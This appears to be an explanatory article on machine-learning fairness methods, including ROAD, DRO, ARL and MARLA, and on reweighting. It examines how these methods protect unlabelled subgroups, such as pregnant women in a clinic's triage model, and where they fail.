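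At a temperature of zero, the weights can concentrate on a few people. Training then hides the sex of the person whose sex is easiest to guess, and repeats this with the next person until the model gives everyone the same score. On Compas, this removed every local gap, but such a model is useless. Grari and colleagues note that choosing a temperature implicitly sets the size of the smallest subgroup that training protects. The temperature therefore acts like the minimum subgroup size in DRO, although the developer can't read the size directly from the temperature.

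ROAD computes the weights with a network instead of the exact formula because the formula depends only on a person's prediction and sex. It could give very different weights to two women of the same age with similar records. A network that takes their features as input tends to give them similar weights, so the weights apply to regions of similar people rather than to isolated individuals. On the law students' data, the simplest network worked best, much as a linear adversary did in ARL.

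### What ROAD achieved

Besides Compas, where ROAD narrowed the widest subgroup gap, Grari and colleagues tested it on the law students' records and a German credit dataset of 1,000 people. The protected attribute was gender in the credit data and race in the other two. Compared with two other adversarial methods and three methods designed to keep models fair on new data, ROAD mostly gave the best combination of accuracy and a small gap in the worst subgroup. The version with exact weights was less consistent.

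The evidence is weakest for small subgroups. On the law and credit data, the researchers kept subgroups with as few as 20 people. At that size, the measured gap can have a standard error of about 22 points.

In the law data, the widest racial gap was smaller with ROAD than with ordinary adversarial debiasing under 11 of the 12 subgroup definitions tested. The exception was 20-year age bands covering both genders, the broadest subgroups in the test. This may be because such large groups come close to the whole population, which ordinary debiasing already targets.

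Accuracy on the law data fell from 72% to 60% under both ROAD and the ordinary adversarial method, while the overall racial gap fell from 44 points to 2. ROAD therefore improved local fairness over the ordinary method without a further loss of accuracy. But all 12 subgroup definitions used age and gender, so the test provides little evidence about traits that the features barely reveal.

Grari and colleagues also tested whether ROAD's advantage held when the population changed. They trained models on the Adult data from 1994 and tested them on census records from 2014 and 2015. ROAD combined accuracy and equalized odds significantly better than its competitors on the later records, but not on the 1994 test data. A plausible reason is that a local gap becomes more visible when the affected subgroup grows.

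### A region with no men in it

ROAD has the same limitation as the measure of local gaps. In a region that contains only pregnant women, there would be no gap for it to close, even if the model refused all of them.

ROAD could still give pregnant women more weight if their scores made their sex easy to guess. Since weights average 1 among women and 4% of women are pregnant, each pregnant woman's weight could reach 25. But the training would then push their scores towards scores that men also receive, regardless of what care the women needed. In the earlier example, 90% of pregnant women with high blood pressure needed an urgent appointment. If the model scored them correctly and few men scored as high, ROAD would push the model harder to change those correct scores.

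In theory, ROAD can also miss gaps in regions that contain both sexes. Grari and colleagues show that if the scores carry no information about sex, the best weights all equal 1. That is right for a model that is fair everywhere, but the scores also carry no information about sex if a gap favouring younger women exactly cancels one favouring older men. On Compas, subgroups with larger gaps tended to get larger weights, so training seems not to get stuck at such an exact balance in practice.

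Methods that target errors compare each decision with the patient's true outcome, so they don't need men for comparison. In the version of the 50/52/2 example where the model makes no mistakes about men, it is wrong about 48% of pregnant women and 1% of everyone else. DRO responds to those errors directly, and ARL can find them if the records contain a clue to pregnancy. Either method would push the model to identify the ill pregnant women it had missed.

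This suggests using both kinds of weight, one for the adversary's loss and one for the task loss. Grari and colleagues mention a second set of weights as a way to handle changing populations, but they left it out to keep the method simple. A second set wouldn't help if the adversary had already removed pregnancy from the representation.

### Should training use the groups it is meant to protect?

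*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on groups defined by sex fixes a model that serves women worse than men. The study was inspired by a chest X-ray model that did better for one sex. Balancing the data by sex had not helped, because the model was using chest drains and heart monitor wires as shortcuts for disease, and these were not equally common in men and women.

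Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation using digits, X-rays, celebrity photographs and online comments. In the X-ray version, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs, the shortcut was a pacemaker, and the protected attribute was sex. In the training data, the shortcut matched the diagnosis for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. In the test data, it matched only half the time, so it did not help predict the diagnosis.

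They trained models with four methods, including a version of DRO that minimises the highest loss among the named groups. The table shows average results over all four datasets for that method and for resampling, which gives each group an equal share of every training batch.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy for the worse-served side of the protected trait | Gap between the two sides |
|---|---|---|
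| None | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| The protected trait | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Shortcut and outcome | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Shortcut, outcome and protected trait | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Training on the protected trait alone was about as useful as training on random groups. The gaps varied by several points between runs, so it is unclear whether training on the protected trait widened them. But the improvement in accuracy from using the shortcut is large enough to trust. Across all four methods, grouping by the protected trait alone reduced overall test performance in 10 of 16 experiments. One of these methods, the conditional adversarial training of Zhao, Coston and colleagues, lost up to 0.14 in AUC on the digits.

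However a developer weights the two sexes, the shortcut still agrees with the diagnosis in 80% to 95% of the training data, so the model keeps relying on it. Giving equal weight to the four combinations of shortcut and diagnosis reduces the agreement to 50%, as in the test data. Alloula and colleagues found that the closer a grouping could bring the training data to the test data, the better the model performed.

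The best groups for training are therefore not always the ones that need protection, although grouping by the protected trait as well as the shortcut and the outcome gave the best result. If the clinic's model neglects pregnant women because it relies on prescriptions for the contraceptive pill, grouping patients by prescription and illness might help them even if the data doesn't record pregnancy. But somebody would first have to find the cause. The experiments also covered only harm from misleading shortcuts, and the model may do badly on pregnant women for other reasons, such as having too few of their records.

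### Tests from 2026

In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared many methods on seven datasets without using group labels in training or tuning. CVaR-DRO performed poorly overall. The comparison also included MARLA, the researchers' own method.

| Accuracy for the worst-served group | Ordinary training | CVaR-DRO | MARLA |
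|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients (GRACE) | 93.3% | 88.7% | 94.2% |
| Intensive care patients (MIMIC-IV) | 72.1% | 38.3% | 78.2% |
| Birds on misleading backgrounds | 69.1% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 57.6% | 60.2% | 82.8% |
| Online comments | 63.2% | 62.9% | 71.6% |
| Pairs of sentences | 66.4% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| Chest X-rays | 41.7% | 50.2% | 75.3% |

CVaR-DRO beat ordinary training on three datasets and did worse on four, though the difference on online comments is negligible. Its worst result, on intensive care patients, seems largely due to tuning. When the researchers used patients' race to choose the settings, but not to train the model, the figure rose from 38.3% to 76.3%. But on the heart patients, choosing settings by age group lowered it from 88.7% to 47.5%. A clinic that can't measure results for any subgroup couldn't reliably tell good settings from bad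 ones.

MARLA starts with an ordinary model and a set of records held back from its training. It gives more weight to records where the model assigned a low probability to the true answer, and finds the directions in the representation along which those records vary most. It then adjusts the model's final scores along those directions only. An upper limit on the weights keeps a few extreme records from dominating. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't recover information missing from the representation, so it would be a poor fit for an encoder trained to hide sex.

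They also prove that an incomplete list of groups can be harmful. Suppose training minimises the highest loss among the groups on a list. There is always at least one group such that, if it is left off, either ordinary training was already a best solution for the remaining groups, or some best solution for them treats the omitted group worse than ordinary training would. Naming some groups therefore doesn't guarantee protection for the others, though the result doesn't show that every omitted group suffers.

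A developer could instead use software to guess the groups and then train on the guesses. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested this approach with a tool that infers group labels from a model's behaviour. The tool's labels for minority groups were 20% accurate in the worst case, and methods that relied on its labels usually corrected less than methods with true labels. The subgroups that most need help may therefore be the hardest to label.

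Weights that follow errors also differ from weights that only balance the data. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested standard reweighting on 3,000 simulated datasets for each of six combinations of group size and base rate. When a group made up 20% of the population and had a higher base rate, reweighting raised the share of its cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, too little to reveal the harm. Small groups with a lower base rate benefited.

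Pregnant women would lose out from reweighting if they needed urgent appointments more often than other patients. According to the paper's formula for logistic regression, reweighting moves each group's predicted odds towards the overall rate. In the earlier example, where half of pregnant patients and 10.8% of all patients needed an urgent appointment, reweighting by pregnancy would lower a pregnant woman's predicted chance of needing one from 80% to 33%. Even if the clinic had a pregnancy column, reweighting by it could do more harm than leaving it out.

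### Noise, accuracy and the size of the group

A method that concentrates on high losses can focus on incorrect records instead of neglected patients. If 30 of the town's 1,000 records (3%) contain the wrong outcome, an accurate model will have a high loss on most of them. The 20 records with the highest losses (the worst-served 2%) could then all have wrong outcomes.

Lahoti and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping outcome labels in the Adult dataset. With α at 20%, DRO did about as well as ARL until more than 20% of the labels were wrong, then deteriorated sharply, while ARL got worse more gradually. Later evidence is more favourable to DRO. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) found that giving more weight to high-loss images still helped when 10% or 20% of the training labels were wrong. The paper's explanation is that mislabelled images have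 erratic losses during training, while images from neglected groups have consistently high ones.

That explanation doesn't cover consistent mistakes in the records. If doctors regularly overlooked an illness in pregnant women, the records would list ill women as healthy. A model that had learned to recognise the illness from other patients' records would appear to be wrong about these women. DRO would give those apparent errors more weight and teach the model to deny these women the care they need.

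Lower accuracy is a serious objection to some of these methods but not all. In tests by Lahoti and colleagues, DRO with its recommended tuning reduced overall AUC on the law students' data from 0.813 to 0.662 and also gave worse results for the worst-off group. ARL raised overall AUC slightly on two of the three datasets. On chest X-rays, CVaR-DRO raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 8.5 points but lowered average accuracy by 15 points. A clinic might accept that trade-off if the errors it prevented were dangerous enough.

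The size of the group is easier to estimate for pregnancy than for most hidden traits. The clinic could learn from public health statistics that about 4% of women are pregnant, and set α at 2% without knowing which patients they are. But α applies to the patients with the highest losses, and those may be a different 2%. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that methods like theirs are hard to evaluate in real use when demographic data is missing. The clinic could train its model without a pregnancy column, but to learn whether the training had helped pregnant women, it would still have to ask a sample of patients whether they were pregnant.
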